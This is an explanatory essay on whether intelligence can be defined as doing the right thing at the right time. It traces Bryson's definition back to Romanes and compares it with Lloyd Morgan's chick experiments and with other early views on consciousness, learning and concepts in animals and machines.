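# Intelligence as Doing the Right Thing at the Right Time: Definitions from Animal Psychology and Their Limits for Machines

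## What does it mean to define intelligence by action in context?

One way to define intelligence is by what a creature or machine can do in its situation, regardless of what it is made of or what, if anything, it feels. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson applies such a definition to machines, describing intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time. She traces the definition to George Romanes, the Victorian founder of comparative psychology, the study of behaviour and mental capacities across animal species, including humans. Hill, Guarino and Dietrich describe the modern field as multidisciplinary, with a special interest in how behaviours develop and evolve.

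Such a definition is appealing because an observer can apply it to a dog, an ant or a piece of software without first determining what goes on inside. It is less clear whether a definition that covers all of these still describes intelligence.

### Bryson's definition

Bryson (2019), in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, attaches a condition to the short phrase. The context has to be one in which doing nothing would be worse, and "doing nothing" means carrying on with no change in behaviour. Context here is the situation in which an agent acts, including the opportunities and threats it presents. To be intelligent in this sense, a system needs three capacities:

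- to perceive contexts for action;
- to act;
- to associate contexts with actions.

Doing the right thing at the right time depends mostly on associating perception with action. A camera can register a scene and a motor can turn a wheel, but unless something links the two, the motor will respond correctly to the scene only by luck.

Bryson also treats intelligence as a kind of computation, which she defines as the transformation of information. Intelligence is the computation that turns a context into an action. Long division only turns numbers into other numbers, so it is computation but not intelligence. She insists that computation is a physical process, not a branch of mathematics, so it takes time, space and energy. This is why the "right time" belongs in the definition. An agent with 100 possible actions has 10,000 possible two-step plans and a million three-step ones, and the number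 grows so quickly that the agent can't check every plan before the moment to act has passed. *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) argues that much of intelligence therefore reuses the results of earlier computation, which survive in evolved bodies, in culture and in the tools people pass on.

In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) define "agent" broadly, as anything that can change the world, including chemical agents. Bleach is therefore an agent, but it is not intelligent because it does not sense the stain and respond to it. They also warn against taking "intelligent" to mean "human-like". Humans are intelligent, and they are also tall and long-lived compared with other vertebrates, but an intelligent thing need not resemble a person any more than a tall thing must.

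This definition is broad enough to include plants and thermostats, and Bryson accepts that. She uses a separate word, "cognitive", for systems that can modify their own intelligence by learning new contexts, new actions or new links between them, which a mechanical thermostat cannot do. She grants that "cognitive" is closer to what people usually mean by "intelligent", so any disagreement about thermostats is partly about which of her two words should have the ordinary meaning. She acknowledges that not everyone uses her terms and says she chose them for clarity.

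### A chick and a caterpillar

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan describes chicks he hatched in an incubator, so that no hen could teach them anything. On the evening of their third day of active life, he gave them two unfamiliar things: a small worm and the yellow and black caterpillar of the cinnabar moth, which most birds find distasteful. The chicks were sleepy and seemed equally wary of both, pecking at them timidly. The next morning they pecked at both again, picked them up and ran off with them. They dropped the caterpillar at once but swallowed the worm with some effort. After that they sometimes pecked at the caterpillar, more often only looked at it, and soon ignored it, while they snapped up fresh worms without hesitation. Morgan got similar results with other chicks when he offered them cinnabar caterpillars and edible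 ones of about the same size, and again with ducklings.

The chick shows all three of Bryson's capacities. It perceives a context, since it can tell the banded caterpillar from the worm by sight. It can act on what it sees by pecking, swallowing, dropping or walking past. And it learns to associate the banded pattern with leaving the caterpillar alone. Morgan illustrates why this last step matters with a chick that might take a ladybird in its beak forty times and find it nasty every time. The experience would have no practical value unless the sight of the insect came to suggest the taste before the next bite.

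The example also explains the odd-looking gloss on "doing nothing". Young chicks peck at almost any small object, and Morgan's birds pecked at buttons, cigarette ash and the capital letters on the newspaper under their feet. A chick that walks past a caterpillar has therefore changed its behaviour, even though it appears to be doing nothing.

A reflex is a fixed, inherited response to a particular stimulus. *TEVSER*, a 2026 theory of how self-representations evolve, describes it as a predefined pathway from sensory input to movement, present from the start of life. The way Morgan's chicks drank was close to a reflex. They ran through a shallow tin of water and took no notice of it until one of them pecked at its own toes and got water in its bill. It then lifted its head and drank.

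An instinct is a more complex adaptive behaviour that members of a species perform without having learned it. The naturalist Douglas Spalding kept young swallows in cages until they had all their feathers, and when he released them they flew straight off. For Morgan, a perfect instinct would not vary or improve with practice. By that standard, pecking was not quite an instinct. One chick about eighteen hours old needed five attempts to seize a piece of egg white.

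Learning is the hardest of these words to define. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They propose that a system learns when processing information from its environment changes the system's properties, so that it could now behave differently and will react differently to that information. They want the definition to cover machines as well as animals, so they avoid the word "experience", which suggests awareness.

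Morgan and Bryson would agree about what the chick did but disagree about which behavior counts as intelligent. Morgan held that intelligence "is founded on experience", so for him the untaught peck belongs mostly to instinct, and intelligence begins when the chick learns from the bad taste. By Bryson's definition, the untaught peck is already intelligent because the chick sees a morsel and responds to it, and learning from the taste makes the chick cognitive.

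Morgan probably underestimated how much a chick inherits. He thought his birds had no inborn knowledge of the nature of anything. *In paired preference tests, domestic chicks innately choose the colour green* (2023) reports that chicks taken straight from dark incubators and given a choice between two objects preferred green to red, so some links between sight and action exist at hatching. Morgan's caterpillar result still holds, because his chicks picked the caterpillar up before they learned to leave it.

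### Definitions and criteria

A definition of intelligence describes what intelligence is, while a criterion is the evidence by which an observer recognises it. Several of the disputes about animals and machines come from confusing the two.

The observer takes avoidance of the caterpillar as evidence that the chick has learned, but a bird might also leave a caterpillar because it is full or frightened. A laboratory version of Morgan's experiment shows how researchers can rule out such explanations. In *Memory reconsolidation impairment by amyloid beta (1–42)*, Tiunova, Diffine and Anokhin (2025) studied memory loss of the kind found in Alzheimer's disease, for which they needed a memory whose timing they could control exactly. They gave two-day-old chicks a dry metal bead, to check that the birds would peck, and then a white bead with a bitter coating. The chicks pecked the bitter bead, shook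 their heads and wiped their beaks. Two hours later the researchers presented an identical bead, now dry, and normally more than 80% of the chicks avoided it. After the final memory test they also offered a bead of another colour and analysed only the birds that pecked it, because a chick that had come to avoid beads in general would otherwise have looked like a good learner.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system has not changed because its behaviour has not. Lövdén and colleagues use the term "behavioral silence" for cases like this, where a system may store a memory and give no outward sign of it. Defining learning as a change in behaviour would rule out such cases, which seems wrong. They therefore define learning as an internal process that alters what a system could do, and treat observed behaviour as evidence of it. *Learning in Plants*, a review of experiments on the touch-sensitive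 plant *Mimosa pudica*, also treats learning as something researchers infer and never observe directly. They have to rule out changes caused by growth, fatigue or daily rhythms.

The best-known criterion for machine intelligence is the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that human judges should conclude that a computer is intelligent if they cannot tell it from a person when conversing by typed messages. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that Turing chose a test because he saw how hard it would be to define intelligence directly. They discuss two objections to the test. The first is that passing is not enough, because a machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table of answers. The second is that passing is not necessary, because the test measures resemblance to humans. At least one person has failed it, after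 a judge decided that no human could know so much about Shakespeare, and a machine may have to fake typing errors and hide how fast it does arithmetic in order to pass.

Legg and Hutter point out that the table objection applies to any test that looks only at external behaviour. A machine that used such a table to turn every context into the right action in time would have all three capacities in Bryson's definition, since nothing in her wording rules out a stored list. A critic who still denies that the machine is intelligent is rejecting the definition, and no further test of the machine will settle that disagreement. Testing with a bead of another colour, however, may well settle doubts about whether a particular chick has learned anything, because those doubts are about the criterion rather than the definition.

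Bryson's definition ties intelligence more closely to test performance than most definitions do, because it concerns what a system can do. But the two still differ, because she defines a capacity and any test samples only a few performances. A system may succeed by luck or fail because the test was badly chosen. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a rat that fails a visual task may still be able to learn the relationship.

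### Four meanings of "self-awareness"

People who ask whether intelligence requires self-awareness may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean conscious experience, the fact that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. The philosopher Ned Block has long complained that even "consciousness" covers too much. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) separates phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access-consciousness, which means that a mental state is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. In an interview with Neil Manson, Block added reflective consciousness and self-consciousness to the things the word covers, and called them "scientifically disparate".

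They may mean recognising oneself, as when an animal treats the figure in a mirror as its own body. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute over which species can do this. Some researchers credit only great apes with the ability, while others include elephants, dolphins and some birds. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a valid test.

Or they may mean metacognition, monitoring one's own knowledge or thinking. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because she can tell she doesn't know the answer. Animals cannot report their doubts in words, so since the 1990s researchers have devised tasks in which an animal can signal uncertainty.

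Finally, they may mean that a system has a model of itself, which is stored information about its own body, state or abilities that it uses when it acts. A robot arm that keeps a record of its length and joint angles has a simple one. Bryson notes that an ordinary smartphone also has information about itself, because its sensors detect when it is turning or falling, though few people would suppose that a phone feels anything when it falls.

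In living things too, cognitive abilities and conscious experience can occur separately. A dog that mistakes its reflection for another dog can still be in pain. Conversely, *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, a review of the neural and behavioural evidence, reports that mammals under anaesthesia can acquire conditioned reflexes, in which a new stimulus comes to trigger an old response. This learning without awareness would seem to satisfy Bryson's condition for being cognitive. According to the same review, however, explicit learning, which yields facts a person can state, usually does require awareness.

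It is safest to keep "consciousness" for experience and "metacognition" for monitoring one's own thinking. "Self-awareness" can then mean a system's representation of itself as itself, with or without experience. Mirror recognition is better treated as a possible criterion for self-awareness than as its definition.

### Two questions about the definition

The definition may be too generous, as thermostats suggest, but it may also be too strict. According to an interview for the Poggio Lab at MIT, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argues in a 2025 book that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predicting system is made of. A program that only forecasts the weather clearly predicts, but it is doubtful that it acts. Bryson's own texts differ slightly on whether action is required. In one, she counts as artificial intelligence any artefact that extends any of the capacities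 related to natural intelligence, so machine vision qualifies by itself. In another, written with Theodorou, she reserves the term for artefacts that are intelligent in the full sense, with perception generating action, though their examples include services whose recommendations people may or may not act on.

The other question is whether the definition leaves out something essential. One possibility is agency in a richer sense than bleach has. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out the view that general intelligence involves pursuing goals adaptively in novel situations, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack it in principle. Consciousness is an older candidate. Bryson resists adding it, along with sentience and intentionality, and says that people complicate the definition this way to evade regulation or responsibility. That may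 be true of some policy documents, and it is a good reason for lawmakers to prefer the simple version. But it is a weak argument about what intelligence is, because people can also have sincere reasons for including consciousness. Bryson and Theodorou give a better reply, that much of the worry concerns moral status, meaning whom a society holds responsible and whom it has a duty to protect. They define those notions separately, so calling a machine intelligent implies nothing about what anyone owes it. Still, Romanes, to whom Bryson traces her definition, included conscious knowledge in his own.

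## Where does the phrase come from, and what did Romanes write?

Romanes's definition of intelligence in *Animal Intelligence* does not contain the phrase "the right thing at the right time", although Bryson credits the phrase to that book. His definition is also longer and stricter than hers.

### Following the references

In her chapter on the ethics of AI, Bryson calls the definition "exceedingly well-established" and traces it to "a seminal monograph on animal behavior". Her footnote cites *Animal Intelligence* (1882) without a page number. In her essay for BBVA OpenMind, she derives her definitions from a 1984 AI textbook by Patrick Winston and from the study of biological intelligence, for which she cites Romanes indirectly, as "Barrows, 2000, attributed to Romanes, 1883".

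Both references are to the same book, despite the different years. Kegan Paul, Trench published it in London in 1882, and D. Appleton published it in New York in 1883. Barrows is most likely Edward Barrows, who compiled *Animal Behavior Desk Reference*, a dictionary of animal behaviour, ecology and evolution whose third edition appeared in 2011. When a dictionary compiler condenses an older author's definition, readers can easily mistake the compiler's words for the author's. That would explain the word "attributed", though this is only a guess.

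The phrase does not appear in Romanes's preface or in his seventeen-page introduction, where he defines "mind", "reflex", "instinct" and "reason". Similar words might occur among the anecdotes in the several hundred pages that follow, on ants, bees, elephants, dogs and monkeys, but they would not be the definition he undertakes to use throughout. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Intelligence in Animals* (1911) quotes a different sentence, about adapting means to ends, as Romanes's definition and calls it ambiguous.

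AI research has closer matches to the wording. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, worked on action selection, the problem of how an agent chooses what to do next. She treated an agent as a collection of modules, each competent at something, and let the choice of action emerge from how the modules excite and inhibit one another. Bryson (2012), who has worked on the same problem, starts *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* from the assumption that the essential role of intelligence is to do the right thing at the right time, without citing a source. *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour* (Bryson, 2015) defines intelligence as the capacity to respond to a perceived environment with an appropriate action in real time, again without citing a source.

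The phrase seems more likely to be one that AI researchers already used, and that Bryson later connected with Romanes, than a quotation from him. But the evidence doesn't prove that she took it from AI, because "doing the right thing" is ordinary English and several people could have arrived at it separately.

### How Romanes argued

Forsdyke, in *Mind*, describes Romanes (1848–1894) as a research associate of Charles Darwin and one of the first to treat mental functions in evolutionary terms. He was also a physiologist who did pioneering work on the nerves and muscles of jellyfish. In psychology, he wanted to show that the human mind had developed continuously from animal minds. Max Müller and Alfred Wallace disagreed, and saw a "Rubicon" between human and animal minds.

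To make his case, Romanes needed a way to tell which animals have minds. He begins with the point that a person is directly aware of her own thoughts and feelings, but can only infer those of another person or an animal from what they do. He calls these activities the "ambassadors" of the other mind. People know which mental states go with their own actions, and they suppose by analogy that similar actions in another creature go with similar states.

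Nobody infers a mind from the flow of a river or the blowing of the wind. Romanes explains that these are too unlike a human body to support the analogy, and that they always do the same thing in the same circumstances. He concludes that evidence of mind has to come from a living organism whose behaviour suggests both consciousness and choice.

The difficulty for Romanes here is that behaviour can look chosen when it is not. A heart beats without its owner choosing or even noticing. A man whose broken back has cut the nervous connection between his brain and his legs will draw his feet away when someone tickles them. He is unconscious of the movement, but anyone watching only his feet would think he meant it.

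Romanes compares such reflexes to a machine worked by an operator. The stimulus touches a spring, and the machine makes the movement heredity built it to make, exactly as it always has. Mental adjustments, by contrast, are variable and hard to predict. He leaves open whether they also follow necessarily from physical causes. The observer's test is whether someone could have predicted the response from the animal's inherited machinery alone.

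Romanes therefore makes learning his criterion. He asks whether the organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones", as a result of its own experience. If it does, he argues, reflexes alone cannot be responsible, because heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to the inherited machinery during one animal's life. For example, a hungry dog that smells meat and eats it may be acting by reflex. But if someone teaches the dog, over several lessons, to leave the meat alone until it hears a certain word, Romanes holds that an observer has exactly the same kind of evidence for the dog's mind as for another person's.

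Romanes thinks that mind probably begins to dawn well before an animal can pass this test, so an animal that never learns may still be conscious and give no evidence of it. *Position* (2026), a paper on why complex systems, including machines, need behavioural tests, similarly concludes from research on animals that failing to detect a capacity does not establish that it is absent. Romanes answers the sceptic who rejects the whole inference by arguing that the same doubts would apply to every human being except the sceptic himself.

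The weakest step in Romanes's argument is the one about heredity. A dog cannot inherit the habit of waiting for a particular word, but it can inherit a nervous system that changes with experience, and those changes might happen unconsciously. Mammals can acquire conditioned reflexes under anaesthesia, for example. Learning therefore shows that a response is not fixed, but showing that the animal is conscious takes a further argument, which for Romanes is the analogy with human beings. He half concedes the problem when he says that the criterion is not "rigidly exclusive", and that adjustments which look mental may have a non-mental element.

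### Reflex, instinct and reason

With a test for mind in hand, Romanes sorts adaptive behaviour into three kinds.

| | Is the animal conscious of acting? | Does it act from its own experience? | Does it know how the means lead to the end? | How uniform is the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | No | No | No | The same response to the same stimulus |
| Instinct | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Similar in all members of the species |
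| Reason or intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often different between individuals |

Romanes defines reason or intelligence as "the faculty which is concerned in the intentional adaptation of means to ends". An animal that uses this faculty consciously knows how the means and the end are related, and it may use the faculty in circumstances new both to itself and to its species. Romanes prefers "intelligence" for the lower degrees of the faculty, mostly because it sounds odd to say that an oyster reasons. An oyster that profits from experience would be intelligent in his sense, because it would have a small amount of the same faculty that people use to draw inferences.

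Romanes uses "instinct" more narrowly than usual, to mean a reflex with consciousness added. The same movement can pass from one class to the other. A newborn baby sucks by reflex, but sucking becomes instinctive once the child is conscious enough to seek the breast. The change can also go the other way, as when a baby gradually learns to close its eyes against an approaching object and the movement later becomes a reflex that works even against the will.

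This leaves a gap between the definitions and the criterion. Instinctive behaviour comes before individual experience, so an animal cannot show by learning that a particular instinct is conscious. In practice, Romanes relies on his general opinion of the animal. He describes a jellyfish that carries its larvae on the inside of its bell. Its digestive tube, which hangs like a clapper, moves to one side and then the other while the larvae dip their long noses in to feed. He says people would probably call this an instinct in a higher animal, but in a jellyfish he attributes it to natural selection alone. The boundary between reflex and instinct therefore depends partly on how highly someone already ranks the species, and Romanes admits that in many cases nobody can draw it with confidence.

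### Sifting the stories

Much of the book consists of stories about animals, and Romanes knew how that might look. He dismissed earlier popular books on the subject as valueless for reference, because their authors had mostly just strung anecdotes together. His own collection was to supply facts for a later work on how minds evolved. At first he meant to accept only observers well known as competent. He found, however, that the most remarkable cases usually came from people nobody had heard of. He thought this only natural, since the odds are against the cleverest animals happening to live under the eyes of the cleverest people. Leaving these cases out would have set the upper limit of a species' intelligence too low, so he adopted three rules for them:

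- never to accept an alleged fact unless someone had put a name to it;
- where the name was unknown and the fact important, to consider whether the observer had much opportunity to be mistaken, which generally meant that the action had to be a marked and unmistakable one;
- to tabulate important reports from unknown observers and look for similar observations by other, independent people.

Correspondents sent Romanes letters in "astonishing numbers", and he quoted only a small percentage of them. Darwin gave him his own notes and clippings on animal intelligence, collected over forty years.

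One story in the first chapter is about an amoeba. On the evening of 2 June 1858, in Bombay, H. J. Carter, a Fellow of the Royal Society, was looking through a microscope when he noticed an amoeba creeping around an acineta, a stalked microscopic organism whose poisonous tentacles amoebae normally avoid. To his surprise, the amoeba climbed the stem and wrapped itself around the acineta's body, covering the opening from which a young acineta was about to emerge. The young have no poisonous tentacles at birth, but they bound away so quickly that a sluggish amoeba would seem to have no chance of catching one. This amoeba took in the young acineta as it came out, then went back down the stem and crept off. Carter watched until it had digested its catch.

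Carter was a competent observer, so Romanes did not need to apply his rules for reports from strangers, and he quotes Carter at length. He still declines to credit the amoeba with even the rudiments of a mind. He is equally strict about a struggle of several minutes that he himself saw between two rotifers, which are microscopic animals with a forceps at the end of the tail. The smaller one seized the larger, which anchored itself to a piece of weed and jerked violently from side to side until it threw its attacker off. Romanes writes that he would have attributed conscious determination to both on appearances alone. But neither had shown that it could learn from experience, so he draws no conclusion.

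The learning criterion is a useful check here because the rules about witnesses guard mainly against invention and careless observation, and much less against misinterpretation. Ten honest dog owners who see the same behaviour may all read the same motive into it, and their agreement will then look like corroboration. The rules also can't correct for selective reporting, since people are more likely to write to a scientist about the day their cat opened the door than about the many days it didn't.

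*Position* calls Romanes's method "introspection by analogy", meaning that he imagined what he would do in the animal's situation. Morgan objected to explaining behaviour by higher mental faculties where lower ones would do. Romanes recognises that the analogy weakens as animals become less like people. He is much less sure that an ant feels the sympathy it seems to show than he would be with a dog, and he claims only that human psychology is the best pattern available for guessing at an insect's. He compares himself to theologians, who can conceive of a divine mind only on the model of the human one.

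### What Bryson changed

Both definitions are about behaviour that suits the situation, but Bryson adds time, while Romanes's definition includes nothing about how quickly an animal must act. Bryson cites work by Heubel and colleagues (2009) on male mollies, small fish that fail to distinguish females of their own species from Amazon mollies, with whom mating brings them no benefit, possibly because a male who pauses to look carefully loses the female to one who does not. The hasty response may be the right one for these fish, even though careful discrimination sounds more intelligent and probably would be by Romanes's definition.

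She also drops four of his requirements: a living organism, conscious knowledge, intention and novelty.

Romanes includes a living organism in his conditions for evidence of mind, but not in the sentence that defines intelligence. Without that requirement, the word "intelligence" can cover a bee, a thermostat and a search engine, which makes them easier to compare. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, makes a related case for a behavioural definition. He thinks it could bring together the work of psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers, who all use the notion of intelligence but agree little about how to characterise it. But without the living organism, Romanes's inference to feelings no longer works, because it relied on the animal's likeness to a human being. If a machine does the right thing at the right time, that alone is no reason to think that it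 feels anything. Bryson readily accepts this, since she holds that intelligence by itself does not make anything a person or give it moral standing.

Encyclopædia Britannica's complaint about ambiguity is fair in the case of conscious knowledge, because Romanes combined two requirements. The animal must know that its action brings about a certain result, and that knowledge must be conscious. Bryson leaves out both requirements, but a definition could keep the knowledge and leave out the consciousness, since a chess program can store the fact that a certain move leads to checkmate whether or not it feels anything.

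An observer loses very little by leaving out consciousness. Romanes thought that a process in the nervous system is the same whether or not a mental process accompanies it, so on his account nobody could find the difference by examining the nerves. Leaving out the knowledge is a greater loss, because knowledge was the main thing that separated reason from instinct. By Bryson's definition, a swallow that flies without lessons and a person who works out how to cross a river are both intelligent. One of the older definitions that Legg and Hutter collect keeps at least some of the distinction, because it requires the animal or person to be "aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective".

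Bryson argues that conscious attention helps an agent learn by concentrating its learning on what it is doing and on what it cannot yet predict. Part of her evidence comes from an experiment with rhesus macaques that Rapp and colleagues reported in 1996. Young monkeys slowed down on some parts of a task, while old ones were quick on all of them, and both groups performed equally well. When the pattern of rewards changed, only the young monkeys learned the new behaviour. Bryson thinks they were using the delay to look for something better, and that this searching goes with conscious attention. She acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated the link with awareness in the laboratory. If she is right, an agent can act intelligently without conscious attention but will miss some chances to improve.

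Leaving out intention lets Bryson separate being intelligent from wanting something. She calls an internet search a highly intelligent process, since it has to pick out a suitable page from billions, but she regards the person who asked for the search as the agent responsible for it. She also says that the makers of AI define its goals. Romanes's definition doesn't allow this separation, because it requires the creature that adapts the means to also intend the end.

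Bryson gives up a way to distinguish Carter's amoeba from a hunter who waits at a burrow. Both are in the right place at the right time. Her 2015 definition excludes an object that always behaves the same way and happens to be well placed, but not the amoeba, which apparently responded to its surroundings. Romanes wanted a word for what the hunter has and the amoeba probably lacks.

Romanes wrote only that an animal "may" exercise reason in new circumstances, so he did not require every intelligent act to be new. Other definitions put more weight on novelty, including one quoted by Legg and Hutter that describes intelligence as the capacity to meet novel situations, or to learn to do so. Humphrey (1976), in *Social Function of Intellect*, defined intelligence by whether an animal changes its behaviour through valid inference from evidence. He classed expecting something because it has happened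 before in similar circumstances as low-level intelligence, and inferring it from a new combination of events as high-level intelligence. Bryson's definition counts routine skill as fully intelligent, even when a species has inherited it. This seems reasonable for a driver who brakes correctly for the thousandth time, but it does not distinguish the driver from a system that would be helpless on an unfamiliar road.

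Bryson can draw part of that distinction with her word "cognitive", which she reserves for systems that can learn. This is very close to Romanes's learning criterion. A dog can learn, as its lessons with the meat show, but a mechanical thermostat cannot. Romanes took such learning as the best available evidence that the dog was conscious, whereas Bryson does not infer consciousness from it.

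## Did the early researchers agree that intelligence requires consciousness?

They did not. Romanes included conscious knowledge in his definition of intelligence. Lloyd Morgan, who raised the chicks, wanted to keep consciousness out of the definition, although he was sure that chicks were conscious. Two Catholic naturalists, St George Mivart and Erich Wasmann, held that an animal could perceive the world and learn from it and still have no intelligence. In 1913 the American psychologist John Watson proposed that psychologists stop asking about consciousness.

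### Morgan's objection

In "On the Study of Animal Intelligence" (*Mind*, 1886), Morgan objected that Romanes's definitions made consciousness essential. Under those definitions, an observer has to find out whether an animal was conscious of what it did to tell an instinct from a reflex, and Romanes had admitted that observers often cannot apply this test.

Morgan also argued from the effects of practice. An action that takes close attention at first becomes automatic, and perhaps unconscious, with repetition. If consciousness is essential to intelligence, a person learning to knit may stop knitting intelligently just as she becomes good at it, which is an odd result. Morgan preferred to study how specially adaptive actions and individual habits begin and develop, since an observer can follow those from outside. This approach is close to Bryson's definition.

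Romanes conceded in *Mind* that he should have written "perception" instead of "consciousness" when he defined instinct. This change removes consciousness from the definition if perceiving only means registering a stimulus and responding to it, but not if it means noticing the stimulus, which requires consciousness. The concession covered only instinct, and his definition of reason still required conscious knowledge.

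Early researchers could leave consciousness out of a definition of intelligence and still include it in their science. In his textbook of comparative psychology, Morgan, like Romanes, holds that people have to interpret other minds by means of their own. He asks the reader to imagine a reasoning chronometer that studies other timepieces. It would explain them all by a mainspring like its own, because nothing in its own works would suggest a pendulum. If it could open them up, it would find many that closely resembled it. But in the kitchen clock it would find weights and a pendulum alongside familiar cogwheels, and it would decline to give an opinion on that clock's psychology.

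Morgan thought that anyone who studied ants and bees carefully would become convinced that they learn from experience. But because their nervous systems differ so much from a vertebrate's, he would not say what their mental states were like, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates.

### Intelligence for humans only

Mivart, an English biologist and a persistent critic of Romanes, denied that animals have any reason or intelligence. Morgan reports in his Encyclopædia Britannica article that Mivart used "reason" for all intellectual perception, whether direct or inferred. Mivart held that animals had only sense perception and "merely practical inferences".

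Wasmann, a Jesuit entomologist who had long studied ants, took a similar view. His *Comparative Studies in the Psychology of Ants and of Higher Animals* (1905) defines intelligence as "the spiritual power of abstraction". He thought that what other psychologists called animal intelligence was only inborn instinct, improved by the individual's sensory experience. He also believed he could prove that animals have no intelligence. A power of abstraction, he argued, would have to show itself in outward actions, above all in a language of arbitrary sounds or written signs, and animals have no language.

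The word "necessarily" in this proof is doubtful. Morgan noted that psychologists still disagreed about whether a child could form the concept "blue" without knowing the word. If a child can, an animal's lack of language does not show that it has no concepts.

The physiologist Albrecht Bethe argued in 1898 that ants and bees are reflex machines without even the simplest perception, though he had no doubt that higher animals are intelligent. Wasmann rejected both claims, writing that ants are no more reflex machines than dogs and apes are intelligent beings. He pointed out that ants from a single colony behave differently in a fight, acquire individual habits and can even become tame. Such ants would pass Romanes's learning criterion, but Wasmann still considered them creatures of instinct. In his view, animals had a mental life but lacked abstraction, so abstraction rather than consciousness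 separated intelligent beings from the rest.

Both men held that animals and people differed in kind, and that evolution could not have led from one to the other. Morgan suspected that such claims rested on "grounds other than scientific". Wasmann gave him some reason to think so by concluding that humanising animals was both unscientific and harmful to the moral order of human society. But a religious or moral motive does not refute the distinction between learning from the senses and thinking in concepts, and Morgan made a version of that distinction himself.

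### Percepts and concepts

In his 1911 Encyclopædia Britannica article, Morgan called Romanes's definition ambiguous. To explain the ambiguity, he returned to the chick that learns to leave caterpillars alone. The sight of a caterpillar has acquired a meaning for the chick, and Morgan used the term "perceptual process" for cases where impressions with such acquired meaning guide behaviour.

Conceptual process also requires the chick to think of "good-for-eating" as something distinct from any particular maggot, and of the maggot as one example of it. Every morsel the chick accepts is edible, but the chick can eat them all without thinking about edibility.

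Morgan described how a teacher might help children to form concepts. She gives them a pile of objects that differ in colour, shape and material, such as a red square of flannel and a blue round piece of wood. The children group the objects by colour and ignore everything else, then do the same for shape and for material. They learn to pick out the one feature that matters for their current purpose.

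Morgan doubted that dogs could do this and cited a test by Dr Alexander Hill. Hill taught his fox terrier to open the side door of a large box by lifting a latch. The dog never found anything inside, but received a piece of biscuit by hand. Hill then put a warm chop bone in the box, left it in a courtyard where the dog would find it alone, and watched from a window. The dog did not at once lift the latch in the usual way. Morgan concluded that it had failed to pick out the latch as the thing that mattered in both situations.

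This is weak evidence because it concerns only one dog, and everything that dog had learned about the box suggested that it was empty and that food came from people. Even a dog that reasoned quite well might have hesitated, although the smell of the bone should have been some evidence to the contrary.

Morgan also noted that the philosopher G. F. Stout and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who wrote the dictionary entry he consulted, allowed the word "intelligence" to cover both processes.

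| | Name for perceptual process | Name for conceptual process |
|---|---|---|
| Wasmann | Instinct, in a wide sense | Intelligence |
| Mivart | Sense-perception | Intelligence |
| Stout and Baldwin | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Morgan | Intelligence | Intellect and reason |

All four rows can describe the same chick. Wasmann calls its avoidance of the caterpillar instinct and Morgan calls it intelligence, but they could agree on every detail of what the bird did and even on what went on in its mind. Morgan concluded that calling animal behaviour intelligent has "little psychological significance" in itself. He thought the useful question was whether perceptual processes could explain the behaviour or whether the explanation also needed concepts. He applied the same distinction to people, and thought that a great many human actions are only perceptually intelligent.

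For Morgan, both processes belonged to conscious experience, so he found Romanes's phrase "conscious knowledge" unclear. A dog that lifts the latch of a gate and walks out has used a means to reach an end. It may be conscious of the latch, the push and the open road as parts of one familiar experience without ever thinking of the latch *as* a means. An observer who knows that the dog is conscious cannot tell from that alone which of Romanes's two classes, instinct or reason, its action belongs to.

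### What learning is evidence of

Morgan kept consciousness out of the definition but still looked for signs of it. Morgan (1900) starts *Animal Behaviour* with a neutral vocabulary. Iron filings behave in a certain way in a magnetic field, and a ship behaves well or badly in a heavy sea, so the word "behaviour" neither implies consciousness nor rules it out.

His example of behaviour that merely looks intelligent comes from *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature less than a hundredth of an inch long. Paramecia gather around the clots of bacteria they feed on, as if they had chosen them. They also gather where there is no food, as if they liked company. The French psychologist Alfred Binet credited microscopic creatures of this kind with memory, fear and choice, but admitted that he could not tell whether any of it was conscious.

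H. S. Jennings of Harvard had simpler explanations. He found that paramecia gather around blotting paper, cotton wool or sponge as readily as around food, and stay there just as long. Contact with almost anything solid slows the beating of the hairs that propel them, so those that bump into an object tend to remain. They also form groups where there is no food, because they give off carbon dioxide, which makes the water faintly acid. A paramecium swims into the acid patch without reacting. When it reaches the far edge, it jerks back, turns and sets off again, so it stays inside. Morgan saw no sign that paramecia profit by experience. He allowed that they may have some dim consciousness, but thought nothing suggested that it guides what they do.

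He used the term "effective consciousness" for consciousness that guides behaviour, and his criterion for it was whether an animal profits by experience. A newly hatched chick may well be aware of seeing a morsel and moving its neck, but its next peck improves because of the taste that follows, not because of that awareness.

Morgan then considered a sceptic who regards the chick as an unconscious automaton. The sceptic can easily explain the first peck, because meal soaked in quinine could make the chick wipe its bill mechanically. But the chick later shakes its head and wipes its bill at the mere sight of the meal. To explain this, the sceptic has to suppose an unconscious association that closely resembles the conscious kind people know in themselves. Morgan thought this was harder to believe than that the chick is conscious, so he *assumed* that learned associations of this sort are evidence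 of effective consciousness.

That argument is weaker now, because conditioning under anaesthesia has made unconscious association much more plausible. Morgan's case also rests mostly on how varied and delicate a chick's associations are, and it is unclear how much variety an unconscious mechanism could produce. His position is, however, consistent with his 1886 article, which objected to making consciousness part of a definition. Here he uses learning as a criterion for consciousness, much as Romanes had.

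### Watson drops the question

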